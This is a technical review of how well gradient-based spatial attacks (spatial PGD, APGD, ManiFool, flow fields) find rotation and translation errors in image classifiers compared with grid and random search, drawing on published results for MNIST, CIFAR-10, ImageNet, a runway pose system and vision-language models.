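Spatial PGD adapts a standard ℓ∞ attack, which changes each pixel value directly by up to a small fixed amount. The ℓ∞ attack has one variable per pixel value, which makes 784 on MNIST, 3,072 on CIFAR-10 and 268,203 on a 299 by 299 colour photograph. These variables are all brightness levels with the same limits, so one step size works for all of them. Spatial PGD has three variables, a rotation angle and two translation distances, and the angle is in a different unit from the distances. It first computes the same pixel gradient, then reduces it to three numbers, one for each variable.

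The two attacks can also differ in how far their steps can take them. MadryLab's *Adversarial rotations and translations for CIFAR10*, the documentation for the public code of Engstrom and colleagues, gives the pixel attack a default limit of 8 brightness levels (out of 255) and 5 steps of 2 levels. Five sign steps can cover 10 levels, enough to reach any edge of the allowed range from the unaltered image. A spatial attack with 5 steps of 0.3 degrees can rotate the image by only 1.5 degrees, in a range 60 degrees wide.

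### Published settings

Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues, in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, a 2017 workshop paper on MNIST, used 200 steps with a step size of 0.01 and gave no units. They planned to try stronger gradient attacks. The full paper of 2019 kept the 200 steps, and there Engstrom and colleagues define the step size as 0.01 times the parameter range. For training, Yang and colleagues use 5 steps of 0.03 pixels for each shift and 0.3 degrees for the angle. They describe these step sizes as following Engstrom and colleagues, which suggests that "range" means the limit on each side (3 pixels and 30 degrees) and not the full width. On this reading, sign steps can move the parameters at most this far from the starting point:

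| Setting | Steps | Size of one step | Farthest shift | Farthest turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, training | 5 | 0.03 pixels, 0.3° | 0.15 pixels | 1.5° |
| Engstrom and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and MNIST | 200 | 0.03 pixels, 0.3° | 6 pixels | 60° |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 200 | 0.24 pixels, 0.3° | 48 pixels | 60° |

The search needs 200 steps to cross the attack space. In 5 steps, it can reach at most a twentieth of each parameter's range, or 1/8,000 of the attack space, so where it ends depends mostly on where it starts.

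Neither group states whether it used sign steps, which greatly affects how far the attack can turn the picture. With raw gradient steps and the slope of 0.02 per degree from the example, 200 steps would turn it by 1.2 degrees instead of 60. To cross the full 60 degrees, the slope would have to average 1 per degree, which would raise the loss by 60. This could hardly happen in practice, because a cross-entropy loss of that size means that the classifier gives the correct class a probability of about e⁻⁶⁰. The 2019 paper gives the step size as a share of the range, which makes most sense as a distance. This suggests sign steps, or some other step of fixed length, but is not conclusive.

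The documented options in MadryLab's public code do not answer the question either. They include two methods for rotations and translations, random draws and a grid, while the settings for gradient steps apply to the pixel attack. Running the CIFAR-10 code with these options can reproduce the grid and worst-of-10 measurements, but not the gradient attack that the paper compares with them.

Yang and colleagues also evaluated classifiers with spatial PGD but do not say how many steps they used for evaluation. They write that their attacks essentially follow the set-up of Engstrom and colleagues, which suggests 200 steps. If they instead used 5 steps, as in training, the attack was much weaker.

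Both papers also omit which transformation the attack returns. An implementation can test only the last point, keep the point with the highest loss, or check the classifier's answer at every point. After 200 steps, the first option tests one transformation per image and the last tests 201, including the starting point. A correct answer can have a higher loss than a wrong one, so only checking every point is sure to record every error the search encounters. This adds almost no computation, because the classifier has already processed every transformed image except the final one to compute the gradients.

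### Restarts, losses and adaptive steps

The simplest way to strengthen the search is to run it from several random starts and count an image as an error if any run finds a transformation that the model misclassifies. If a single run succeeds on a given image with probability 0.2, at least one of ten independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. The ten starting points are random transformations, so an evaluator who also checks them gets a worst-of-10 search as part of the attack. Engstrom and colleagues describe a random start but mention no restarts.

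Another option is to change the loss. The pixel attack in MadryLab's code can replace cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which is based on the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the correct class. This difference is positive when the classifier is wrong and negative when it is right. If the attack space contains any error, a transformation that maximises this difference is therefore an error (ties aside), whereas one that maximises cross-entropy may not be. The search may still fail to find such a transformation.

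A fixed step size is also a compromise. Near a peak in the loss, a sign step of 0.3 degrees can jump back and forth over the top, but much smaller steps would take too long to cross the attack space. Auto-PGD (APGD), a pixel attack that Croce and Hein published in 2020, starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, applied APGD to a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway. A network finds the four corners of the runway, and a geometric solver computes the position from them. The attack could change the camera's roll angle and, in some tests, the contrast. The loss is the distance in metres between the estimated and true positions, so its gradient must be computed through both the solver and the network.

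The usual solver has no gradient, so Theau and Ducoffe replaced it with a differentiable one during the attack. On 1,000 images, both solvers had a median error of 2.2% when given the true corners. With corners from the network, the median error was 5.9% for the usual solver and 6.8% for the substitute, whose average error rose to 58.6% because of a few very bad estimates. APGD did no better than random sampling, and Theau and Ducoffe conclude from the solver comparison that the substitute did not cause this. But they compared the solvers' estimates, not the gradients that APGD follows, so the substitute may still have contributed. Grid search and random sampling need no gradient, so they can test the original system directly.

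### ManiFool

ManiFool, a method that Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard published in 2018, also follows gradients but starts from the pixels. A CIFAR-10 picture is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value. As the three transformation parameters vary, the transformed picture traces out a curved three-dimensional surface in that space, called a manifold. Most changes to the pixels move the picture off this surface, so that no rotation or translation could have produced it. Yang and colleagues class ManiFool as an attack that works on the input image and projects onto the surface, rather than one that works on the parameters.

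The projection changes the direction of the search. Let h be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and let J be the table of slopes ∂V/∂δu, ∂V/∂δv and ∂V/∂θ, with one row for each pixel value and one column for each parameter. Then

- the gradient that spatial PGD uses is Jᵀh
- the projection of h onto the surface corresponds to the parameter change (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀh

The extra factor corrects for how strongly each parameter changes the picture. Suppose that a shift of one pixel changes the picture by 5 units of overall pixel difference, a turn of one degree changes it by 1, and the corresponding columns of J are at right angles. Let the loss rise by 0.40 per pixel and 0.08 per degree. With a step size of 1, a raw gradient step would shift the picture by 0.40 pixels and turn it by 0.08 degrees, so the shift would change the picture 25 times as much as the turn. The projected step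 is 0.40/25 = 0.016 pixels and 0.08/1 = 0.08 degrees, and each part changes the picture by 0.08 units. The projected step has the same effect on the picture whether angles are measured in degrees or radians.

ManiFool, like Manitest, measures robustness by distance along the surface. Engstrom and colleagues object that such a distance is harder to interpret than a range of pixels and degrees. They also doubt that ManiFool comes close to the results of an exhaustive search, since it too follows gradients. If ManiFool misses a nearby error and finds a more distant one, the classifier looks more robust than it is.

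### Spatial attacks in public libraries

An attack's name in a software library does not show whether it uses gradients or which transformations it covers. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.spatial* defines a test with separate switches for rotations and translations, default shifts of up to 5 pixels and an option to stop early. It has no setting for gradient step size, which suggests that it tries a list of values. The default shift limit exceeds the 3 pixels that Engstrom and colleagues allow on small images, so the test's results are not comparable with theirs unless the evaluator changes that limit.

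AdverTorch, another attack library, had a "spatial transform attack" that implemented a 2018 method by Xiao and colleagues. MasanoriYamada pointed this out in *add simple spatial transform attack*, a request to the library's developers, and asked them to add the simpler grid or random search over rotations and translations. The 2018 method moves individual pixels by different amounts while keeping the overall distortion smooth. It can bend a digit's strokes, which no rotation or translation can do, so accuracy under this attack is not an estimate of robust accuracy over the attack space used here.

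## What the attacks report on the same models

Engstrom and colleagues ran grid search, spatial PGD and worst-of-10 on the same classifiers, with each attack limited to rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and translations of up to 3 pixels (24 on ImageNet). Grid search tries 775 transformations per image, spatial PGD takes 200 gradient steps, and worst-of-10 tries ten random transformations.

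The classifiers are convolutional networks. The MNIST one is a small network adapted from a programming tutorial, and the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet ones are ResNets, a standard design at the time. For each dataset, the table compares a classifier trained in the standard way with two trained on randomly transformed pictures. The transformations for "Augmented 30" came from the attack space, while those for "Augmented 40" came from a wider range, with angles up to 40 degrees and shifts up to 4 pixels (32 on ImageNet). Standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already includes random cropping, so even the standard classifiers for those datasets were trained on some shifted pictures.

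| Classifier | Natural | One random draw | Spatial PGD | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, augmented 30 | 99.53% | 99.35% | 98.78% | 98.33% | 95.79% |
| MNIST, augmented 40 | 99.34% | 99.31% | 98.74% | 98.49% | 96.95% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented 30 | 90.02% | 90.92% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.92% |
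| CIFAR-10, augmented 40 | 88.83% | 91.18% | 85.48% | 80.47% | 61.69% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, augmented 30 | 65.96% | 68.60% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet, augmented 40 | 66.19% | 67.58% | 66.14% | 51.11% | 33.86% |

### Ten random draws against 200 gradient steps

Grid search finds far more errors than spatial PGD. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classifies 62.69% of test images under spatial PGD but only 2.80% under grid search. So for at least 59.89% of the test images, grid search finds an error and spatial PGD does not. The corresponding minimum is 53.82% for the standard MNIST classifier and 31.70% for the standard ImageNet classifier.

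The grid tries nearly four times as many transformations as spatial PGD, which could explain this. But the number of transformations can't explain why accuracy is also lower under worst-of-10 than under spatial PGD on all nine classifiers, since worst-of-10 tries only about a twentieth as many. The difference is under half a point on the augmented MNIST classifiers, where few images are misclassified. It is at least 5 points on the six CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, including 42.56 points on the standard CIFAR-10 classifier.

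The gap between accuracy under spatial PGD and under the grid varies too much between models for a reader to correct a gradient-based figure by subtracting a fixed amount. Spatial PGD gives almost the same accuracy for the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, 62.69% and 63.12%, but the grid gives 2.80% and 31.42%. On CIFAR-10, training on transformed pictures from the attack space adds 23 points of accuracy under spatial PGD and 56 points under the grid. Under spatial PGD, augmented 30 scores slightly higher than augmented 40 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while augmented 40 scores higher on both under worst-of-10 and the grid. The differences under spatial PGD are small enough to be chance (0.04 and 0.44 points), but the difference under the grid on CIFAR-10 is 2.77 points.

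Random accuracy is a useful baseline for spatial PGD because the search begins at a random transformation. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier labels 60.93% of images correctly after a single random transformation and 62.69% after 200 gradient steps, so the steps seem to have made the attack slightly weaker than its starting point. Chance is unlikely to explain the 1.76-point gap, since the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.7 points with 10,000 test images.

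If an attack checked the classifier's answer at its random starting point, accuracy under the attack could exceed accuracy under a random transformation only by chance. Either this attack did not check that answer, or it drew its starting points from a narrower range than the random test did. On the standard ImageNet classifier, the gradient steps lowered accuracy by only 0.27 points more than a single random draw. They had a larger effect on other classifiers, lowering accuracy from 94.23% to 79.84% on the standard MNIST classifier and from 90.92% to 85.92% on the CIFAR-10 classifier trained with augmentation up to 30 degrees.

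Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether the attacks succeed only because a transformation pushes part of the picture out of the frame. They added a black margin around every picture so that the whole picture stayed visible. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier then had an accuracy of 25.51% under worst-of-10 and 6.55% under the grid, and the standard ImageNet classifier had 29.51% and 15.38%. Both attacks therefore still work without this cropping. The published results for this setting do not include the gradient attack.

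### The check against natural accuracy

The ImageNet classifier augmented to 30 degrees has an accuracy of 66.05% under spatial PGD, slightly higher than its 65.96% on unaltered images. A search that also tries the unaltered image can't raise accuracy, because every image that the classifier gets wrong unaltered would count as an error. Engstrom and colleagues printed the same two figures in the conference version of their paper, so this is probably not a slip in the preprint.

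This classifier's accuracy under the gradient search is 0.09 points above its natural accuracy because the search starts from a higher level. The classifier was trained on transformed pictures and does better on them than on unaltered ones, with a random accuracy of 68.60%. The gradient search lowers that figure by only 2.55 points.

The 66.05% is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but natural accuracy is a tighter one here. Testing on the unaltered images would therefore have been more informative than running 200 gradient steps on each of them. Grid search lowers the upper bound to 32.90%.

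The grid passes this check because its middle point is the unaltered image, so grid accuracy can't exceed natural accuracy for any classifier, however poorly the other 774 points cover the attack space. The 7,500-point grid of Yang and colleagues omits the unaltered image, so it could fail the check even though it is much denser.

Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that an attack is good. On the ImageNet classifier augmented to 40 degrees, spatial PGD passes by only 0.05 points (66.14% accuracy, compared with 66.19% natural accuracy), while the grid lowers accuracy to 33.86%. Failing the check is more informative, because it means the evaluator left out a transformation that takes one run of the classifier to test. Any attack can include that test, and an attack with a random start can also test its starting point. Counting an image as an error if any of these transformations fools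 the classifier would have made the 66.05% impossible and, apart from chance variation, would have brought the 62.69% on CIFAR-10 to random accuracy or below.

### An adaptive gradient attack on a landing system

The fixed step size might have limited spatial PGD in 2019. Theau and Ducoffe attacked their runway system with APGD, which adjusts its own step size. They compared APGD with random sampling and GeoRobust, a gradient-free search that repeatedly divides the attack space into smaller boxes.

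The system uses a network, YOLOv8-Pose, to find the runway's corners and a solver to compute the position from them. The network proposes candidate runways, each with a confidence score, and a selection stage passes the corners of the highest-scoring one to the solver if that score is at least 0.25. A picture survives an attack if the estimated position stays within 1,000 metres of the true one. If the system finds no usable runway, the error counts as 5,000 metres. The survival rate is the share of pictures that survive, so an attack that misses failures overestimates it, just as it would overestimate robust accuracy.

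Theau and Ducoffe ran the attacks on 100 randomly chosen pictures of landing approaches. They filled empty space by reflecting each picture at its edges, so the attacks could not exploit black borders. A contrast factor of 1 leaves the contrast unchanged.

| What the attack may change | Limits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roll angle | From ±2° up to ±30° | APGD does no better than random sampling; GeoRobust has the lowest survival rate at every limit |
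| Roll angle | ±15°, with 0.1 to 5 seconds per picture | APGD and GeoRobust both lower the survival rate, at different speeds |
| Roll angle and contrast | From ±2° and 0.9–1.1 up to ±30° and 0.4–2.5 | APGD falls behind random sampling; GeoRobust brings survival to nearly 0% at the widest limits |
| Roll angle and contrast | ±10° and 0.7–1.4, with 0.1 to 5 seconds per picture | APGD's median error levels off at about 500 metres; GeoRobust's passes 1,000 metres within 2 seconds |

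In the last test, the median error under GeoRobust was above 1,000 metres, so it broke at least half of the pictures. The median under APGD was 500 metres, so it broke at most half, even with 5 seconds per picture.

This supports the 2019 result with a newer network, a different task and a better gradient method. But the test used only 100 pictures, so a survival rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, and a narrow gap between APGD and random sampling could be chance. Theau and Ducoffe also left out grid search, which would have needed little compute here. Roll angle was the only parameter, so 61 angles cover the range from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 1 degree. Without a grid search, there is no independent measure of how many failures GeoRobust missed.

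They attribute APGD's failure to the shape of the loss landscape. Their check of the substitute differentiable solver makes the solver a less likely cause but does not rule it out.

The selection stage is another possible cause, and the solver check does not test it. The loss depends on the corners of the selected candidate, so its gradient describes how those corners move as the picture turns, not how the confidence scores change. Suppose a turn of 8 degrees lowers the best candidate's score from 0.40 to 0.26 while its corners barely move. One more degree takes the score below 0.25, the system stops detecting the runway, and the error jumps to 5,000 metres. The gradient at 8 degrees does not reflect this jump, but random sampling and GeoRobust can find the failure by trying 9 degrees.

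Theau and Ducoffe recognise these jumps when they discuss GeoRobust. Its convergence guarantee requires the same candidate to stay selected throughout the attack space, so they exclude translations. They do not separate failures caused by lost or switched candidates from those caused by badly placed corners, so their results can't show how much of APGD's weakness comes from the selection stage and how much from the landscape within one candidate.

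In their last experiment, Theau and Ducoffe sort the pictures into four groups by distance from the runway and look for the smallest roll limit at which an attack brings each group's survival rate below 10%. GeoRobust needed about 15 degrees for pictures taken within 2,600 metres, and about 30 degrees at medium and long range. In most groups, APGD did not bring the rate below 10% even at 45 degrees, the end of the tested range. Theau and Ducoffe call this smallest roll limit a boundary of "guaranteed robustness".

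An attack's failure up to 45 degrees doesn't guarantee robustness, because the attack may have missed errors that exist. GeoRobust showed that APGD did miss such errors by breaking more than 90% of the pictures within much smaller limits. The criterion is also too loose to support a guarantee. A group would count as robust even if an attack broke 85% of its pictures at 45 degrees, because with 15% surviving, the attack would still reach the boundary.

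### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of gradient, random and grid search on current image classifiers. Recent studies of newer networks test a fixed list of transformations and run no gradient attack. They show that these networks fail under small shifts and rotations, but not which attack finds the failures best.

*Alias-Free ViT* compares two grids of cyclic shifts on ImageNet. Each contains 13 × 13 = 169 shifts, including the unaltered image. One grid reaches 6 pixels in each direction in whole-pixel steps, and the other reaches 3 pixels in half-pixel steps. The networks are two sizes of XCiT, a vision transformer. One modified version chooses its subsampling positions to suit each image, which makes it invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts. The alias-free version filters out fine detail that subsampling would otherwise distort.

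| Network | Natural | Whole-pixel grid | Half-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| XCiT-Nano, adaptive subsampling | 68.4% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| XCiT-Small, adaptive subsampling | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

Shifts alone lower the accuracy of the unmodified XCiT-Nano by 19.5 points. How the two modified networks compare also depends on the grid. With whole-pixel shifts, the adaptive subsampling and alias-free versions of XCiT-Small both score 81.3%, and the adaptive subsampling version loses none of its natural accuracy. With half-pixel shifts, it scores 2.9 points lower than the alias-free version. A grid can therefore miss a class of errors if its points match the shifts that a network was built to handle.

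Vision-language models answer written questions about a picture. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels in steps of 4, and rotated them by 30 degrees in each direction. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran similar tests on newer models. Both studies report how often a single transformation changes the model's answer, and the share of pictures for which at least one of the tested transformations changes it.

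| Model | Shifts: average | Shifts: at least one | Rotations: average | Rotations: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.2% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 16.6% |

The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are from Rosenfeld and colleagues, who tested both on 560 pictures. Wani and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-2B on a different set of questions, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. For each model, testing several shifts finds more than twice as many unstable pictures as a single shift does on average. The lists of shifts are short, and a denser search could only raise the "at least one" figures.

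The table reports changes of answer rather than errors, and many of the changes were corrections. Wani and colleagues counted 694 changes from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right under shifts, and 390 and 262 under rotation. Rotation can also change the correct answer, as Rosenfeld and colleagues point out with the question "Is the squirrel climbing up?". The table therefore can't be converted into robust accuracy.

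Outside evaluators could run spatial PGD on open models such as Qwen3-VL, but not on GPT-4o or Gemini, because the developers don't release those networks' internals. One example from Rosenfeld and colleagues suggests that the gradient might be a poor guide on open models too. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and shifting the picture by two pixels changed the answer from yes to no. The probability of the answer swung widely from one small shift to the next instead of staying close to one half.

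## Why gradient ascent misses the worst transformation

Engstrom and colleagues blame the failure of spatial PGD on the shape of the loss landscape. Spelled out, their explanation depends on three claims:

1. On many images the loss has several local maxima, which are points where every small change of the transformation lowers it. Many of these maxima are low, and the classifier is still right there. In other places the loss is nearly flat.
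2. Gradient ascent with small steps climbs to the maximum whose basin contains its starting point. A basin is the set of starting points that lead to the same maximum. Where the loss is flat, the search has little slope to follow.
3. With only three parameters, there are few directions in which the search could escape from a low maximum.

If all three hold, a search from one random start will often end at a harmless transformation even though a harmful one exists elsewhere in the attack space.

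### The evidence for a rugged landscape

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the cross-entropy loss against horizontal shift and angle for one random image from each dataset, and for four more per dataset in an appendix. They describe many low local maxima, though on MNIST they saw fewer maxima and large flat regions. Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, plotted the same two parameters for three MNIST images. The two studies plotted fewer than 20 images in total, and neither counted the maxima or reported how many of them the classifier gets right.

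The plots also leave out the vertical shift. At a point that looks like a peak in the plots, changing the vertical shift may still increase the loss, so gradient ascent could move past it. The plots may therefore show more peaks than would stop the search.

The flat regions may come partly from the loss function. With two classes, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is 1 − p times the slope of the difference between the class scores, where p is the probability of the correct class. At p = 0.9999, the loss is 5,000 times flatter than at p = 0.5, even if the scores change just as fast. Raw gradient steps would almost stop there, but sign steps would not, nor would an attack that follows the score difference by using the Carlini-Wagner loss.

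Results from more images support the claim that the landscape is uneven. Engstrom and colleagues, using 50 ImageNet pictures, and Yang and colleagues, using 100 from CIFAR-10, found that the angles that fool a classifier often fall into separate groups. If a classifier is wrong at −20 and 10 degrees but right at 0, the highest wrong score exceeds the correct score at −20 and 10 but not at 0, so the difference between the two scores has at least two peaks. An attack would succeed by reaching either one. The separate groups therefore show that the landscape has several peaks, but they don't show that it has low peaks where a search gets stuck.

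Yang and colleagues also found that the fooling angles are more fragmented after mixed training than after training on only the worst images or mixed training with a penalty. If fragmentation were the main obstacle, spatial PGD should find a larger share of the errors on the less fragmented classifiers, but their CIFAR-10 accuracy figures don't show this. The drop in accuracy under spatial PGD was 12% of the drop under grid search after mixed training, 9% after worst-only training and 13% after mixed training with a penalty. This is a rough test because these three classifiers were trained against spatial PGD, while those in the angle plots were trained on random draws.

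Barbany Mayor had a similar problem with a search that doesn't use gradients. The search draws each new transformation near the best one so far, widening the range after a success and narrowing it after a failure. During training the range tended to shrink to nothing, for example at a local maximum, so Barbany Mayor added a rule that resets it. This suggests that any search that looks only near its current point can get stuck, though it doesn't prove that the maxima were low, because the range would also shrink at the highest maximum.

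### A narrow peak between −30 and 30 degrees

A made-up example with the angle as the only parameter shows how much the starting point matters. The classifier has two classes, so it is wrong exactly when the loss exceeds ln 2, or 0.693. The loss is linear between the angles in the table.

| Angle | −30° | −18° | −4° | 4° | 9.5° | 11° | 12.5° | 24° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
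| Loss | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Of the four local maxima of the loss, only the one at 11 degrees is an error. Gradient ascent reaches it only from starting angles between 9.5 and 12.5 degrees, which cover 3 degrees of the 60-degree range. At 9 degrees, the loss increases toward smaller angles, so a search that starts there climbs to the correctly classified maximum at 4 degrees, even though the error is only 2 degrees away in the other direction.

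One random start lands in the right basin with probability 3/60, or 5%. In general, if a share q of the starting points leads to an error, then r independent starts find one with probability

1 − (1 − q)^r

With q = 0.05, ten starts succeed 40% of the time and 31 starts 80%. An evaluator needs 59 starts to reach 95%.

The classifier is wrong only between 10.09 and 11.91 degrees, a range of 1.81 degrees. A random angle falls in this range with probability 3%, and following the gradient from a random start raises the chance of reaching it only to 5%. The gain is small because the gradient helps only when the search is already on the slopes of the peak, which are narrow.

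A grid with 2-degree gaps tries 31 angles. If the peak's position were random, one of them would fall in the 1.81-degree range with probability 1.81/2, or 91%. In this example the grid misses the range, because its nearest angles are 10 and 12 degrees, where the loss is 0.60. But 91% from 31 runs of the classifier compares well with 80% from 31 gradient searches of up to 200 steps each.

Adding shifts makes each random start less likely to succeed. If the basin covers 5% of the angles and a quarter of the range of each shift, then q = 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.3%, and a 95% chance of success requires about 960 starts. Real classifiers often have many error regions per image, in which case q is the combined share of all the regions' basins.

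### Why pixel attacks fare better

The usual argument is that an attack is less likely to get stuck at a local maximum when it has more directions to move in. A point where the gradient is zero is a maximum only if the loss curves downwards in every direction. If each independent direction were equally likely to curve up or down, all three (one rotation and two translations) would curve down with probability 1/8. For the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the probability would be about 10^−925, so a pixel attack would hardly ever get stuck.

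Pixel attacks stop at many different maxima. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD on pixels from 100,000 random starts per image, for a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The searches ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed region would be, but their final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. It therefore matters little which maximum a pixel attack reaches, because they are all about equally high.

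A possible reason is that the rise in loss is a sum of many small parts. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the slopes of the loss for each pixel value, and each value may change by ε, the loss can rise by about

ε · (|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h₃₀₇₂|)

If the loss is equally steep in every pixel value, a search that moves 5% of the values in the wrong direction still achieves 90% of the possible increase in loss. A spatial search has no such margin for mistakes. In the example above, it finds no error if it settles at −18 degrees instead of 11.

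Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that, despite the evidence for equal maxima, isolated maxima with a much higher loss could exist. If none of 100,000 starts reaches such a maximum, its basin probably covers less than 0.003% of the starting points, but in 3,072 dimensions even a fairly wide basin can cover a far smaller share. Grid search can't rule these maxima out, because testing just two settings for each of the 3,072 pixel values would require 2^3072 pictures. For rotations and translations, grid search is feasible and provides an independent check, which is how researchers found that spatial PGD misses so much.

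Recent work with restarts mostly agrees with Mądry and colleagues on ℓ∞ perturbations. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a training method, reports that a CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell only nominally when the attack used more steps or more starts. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attacks with three starts per image succeeded on more images than attacks with one, but the same type of network remained more vulnerable. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), which limits the overall size of the change instead, ranked 20 networks using one start and then five, and the two rankings had a correlation above 0.97.

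*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) reports results for attacks with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes. On 700 ImageNet pictures, one run of APGD fooled a ResNet-50 on 88.71%, and the best of five runs fooled it on 92.43%. If every picture had the same 88.71% chance in each run, five runs would have fooled it on almost all of them. Most pictures that survived the first run therefore survived the other four too, either because no misclassified version exists within the limit or because all five runs missed it.

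Another of their experiments shows that APGD can miss errors. They added a second limit, on the change to any single pixel value, and APGD's success rate against a vision transformer rose from 63.50% to 78.75%. Every change that meets both limits also meets the first, so the original attack must have missed errors on at least 15% of the pictures. Gradient attacks on pixels can therefore miss many errors too, though not on the scale of spatial PGD.

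### Flow fields as a test of geometry against dimension

Spatial PGD differs from a pixel attack in moving the picture's content instead of changing brightness, and in having three variables instead of thousands. Flow-field attacks separate these two differences, because they move content but have many variables. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives every pixel its own horizontal and vertical displacement, which makes 1,568 variables on MNIST and 2,048 on CIFAR-10. Bilinear interpolation fills in the new picture, as it does for rotations.

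Xiao and colleagues look for the displacements that minimise

(highest other score − score of a chosen wrong class, or 0 if this is negative) + 0.05 · (unevenness of the displacements)

The unevenness is the sum of the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels. The gradient search made three MNIST networks predict the chosen wrong class on 99.95% to 100% of images, and two CIFAR-10 networks do so on 99.56% and 98.84%.

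A gradient search can therefore work even when it moves content through interpolation, which causes jumps in the slope. It can also work on an uneven landscape. *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces* (2018) describes the function that this attack minimises as highly non-convex, yet the attack almost always succeeds. Both points support low dimension as the obstacle.

However, the flow attack's high success rate may reflect its larger choice of errors rather than a better search. Every small rotation or shift is also a flow field, but most flow fields are neither, so the flow attack has far more possible errors to find. Its displacements are also penalized but have no fixed limit. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) sets a firm limit but still uses two variables per pixel.

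The penalty also biases the attack against rotations. A shift moves all pixels equally, so it adds no penalty. In a 30-degree rotation, the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by 2 sin 15°, or 0.52 pixels. An MNIST image has 1,512 pairs of neighbours, so the rotation adds 0.05 × 1,512 × 0.52, or about 39, to the quantity the attack minimizes. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that flow attacks tend to rearrange pixels within small regions instead of transforming the whole shape, whatever the weight of the penalty, so their effect may be closer to that of pixel attacks than to that of rotations.

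A better experiment would keep the same limits and loss but add variables in stages, from three for the whole picture to a few per region and finally two per pixel. The closest existing work is *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), which studies how three-dimensional objects in unusual poses fool classifiers. The gradients computed through its rendering software were noisy, and slopes estimated from small trial changes in pose worked better. Replacing one rotation with a chain of 50 also helped the gradient search.

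A chain of 50 rotations is itself a rotation, so the extra variables added no new poses. They also can't help the search escape a true local maximum, because any small change to the 50 rotations makes only a small change to the pose. The improvement must have come from less noise or a different step length. In that case, at least, part of the problem was how the search used the gradient rather than the local maxima.

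### Were the published attacks badly tuned?

Low local maxima don't explain all the published figures. Gradient ascent raises the loss from any starting point, so its end points should fool the classifier more often than its starting points, however many local maxima there are. In the example with the narrow peak, the chance of fooling the classifier rises from 3% to 5%. But the standard CIFAR-10 classifier of Engstrom and colleagues was right slightly more often after 200 gradient steps than after one random draw. A right answer can have a higher loss than a wrong one, but this would have to happen often to cancel the benefit of gradient ascent.

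Steps that were too short, steps that kept jumping over narrow peaks, or starts from a narrower range would fit this figure better.

Recording the average loss at each step of spatial PGD would be a simple way to tell these explanations apart. The loss would level off at a low value if the search reached low maxima, and would hardly rise if the steps were too short. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) records the average loss at each step of a 20-step pixel attack, and finds that it climbs and then levels off. Neither Engstrom and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report these losses for spatial PGD.

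Several faults could have weakened the attack, and researchers have tested few of them on rotations:

| Possible fault | Remedy | Evidence for rotations and translations |
|---|---|---|
| Too few starts | Restarts | No test by Engstrom and colleagues or Yang and colleagues |
| Unsuitable loss | Score difference instead of cross-entropy | No test by either group |
| Attack returns its last point | Check the answer at every point | Neither group states which point it used |
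| Fixed step size | Adaptive steps | Theau and Ducoffe tested APGD on a landing system, where it did no better than random sampling over the roll angle |

The effect of restarts can be partly predicted without an experiment. If the evaluator checks the ten random starting points themselves, the attack includes a worst-of-10 attack, which would have lowered the standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from about 63% to about 20% or lower. So the objection is right that better settings would have closed much of the gap with grid search. But that improvement would come from random sampling, and the value of the gradient steps would still be unknown.

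Theau and Ducoffe's result suggests that the step size isn't the only reason gradient ascent misses the worst transformation. It doesn't rule out problems with the other settings, and the detector's selection stage may have kept failures from showing up in the gradient.

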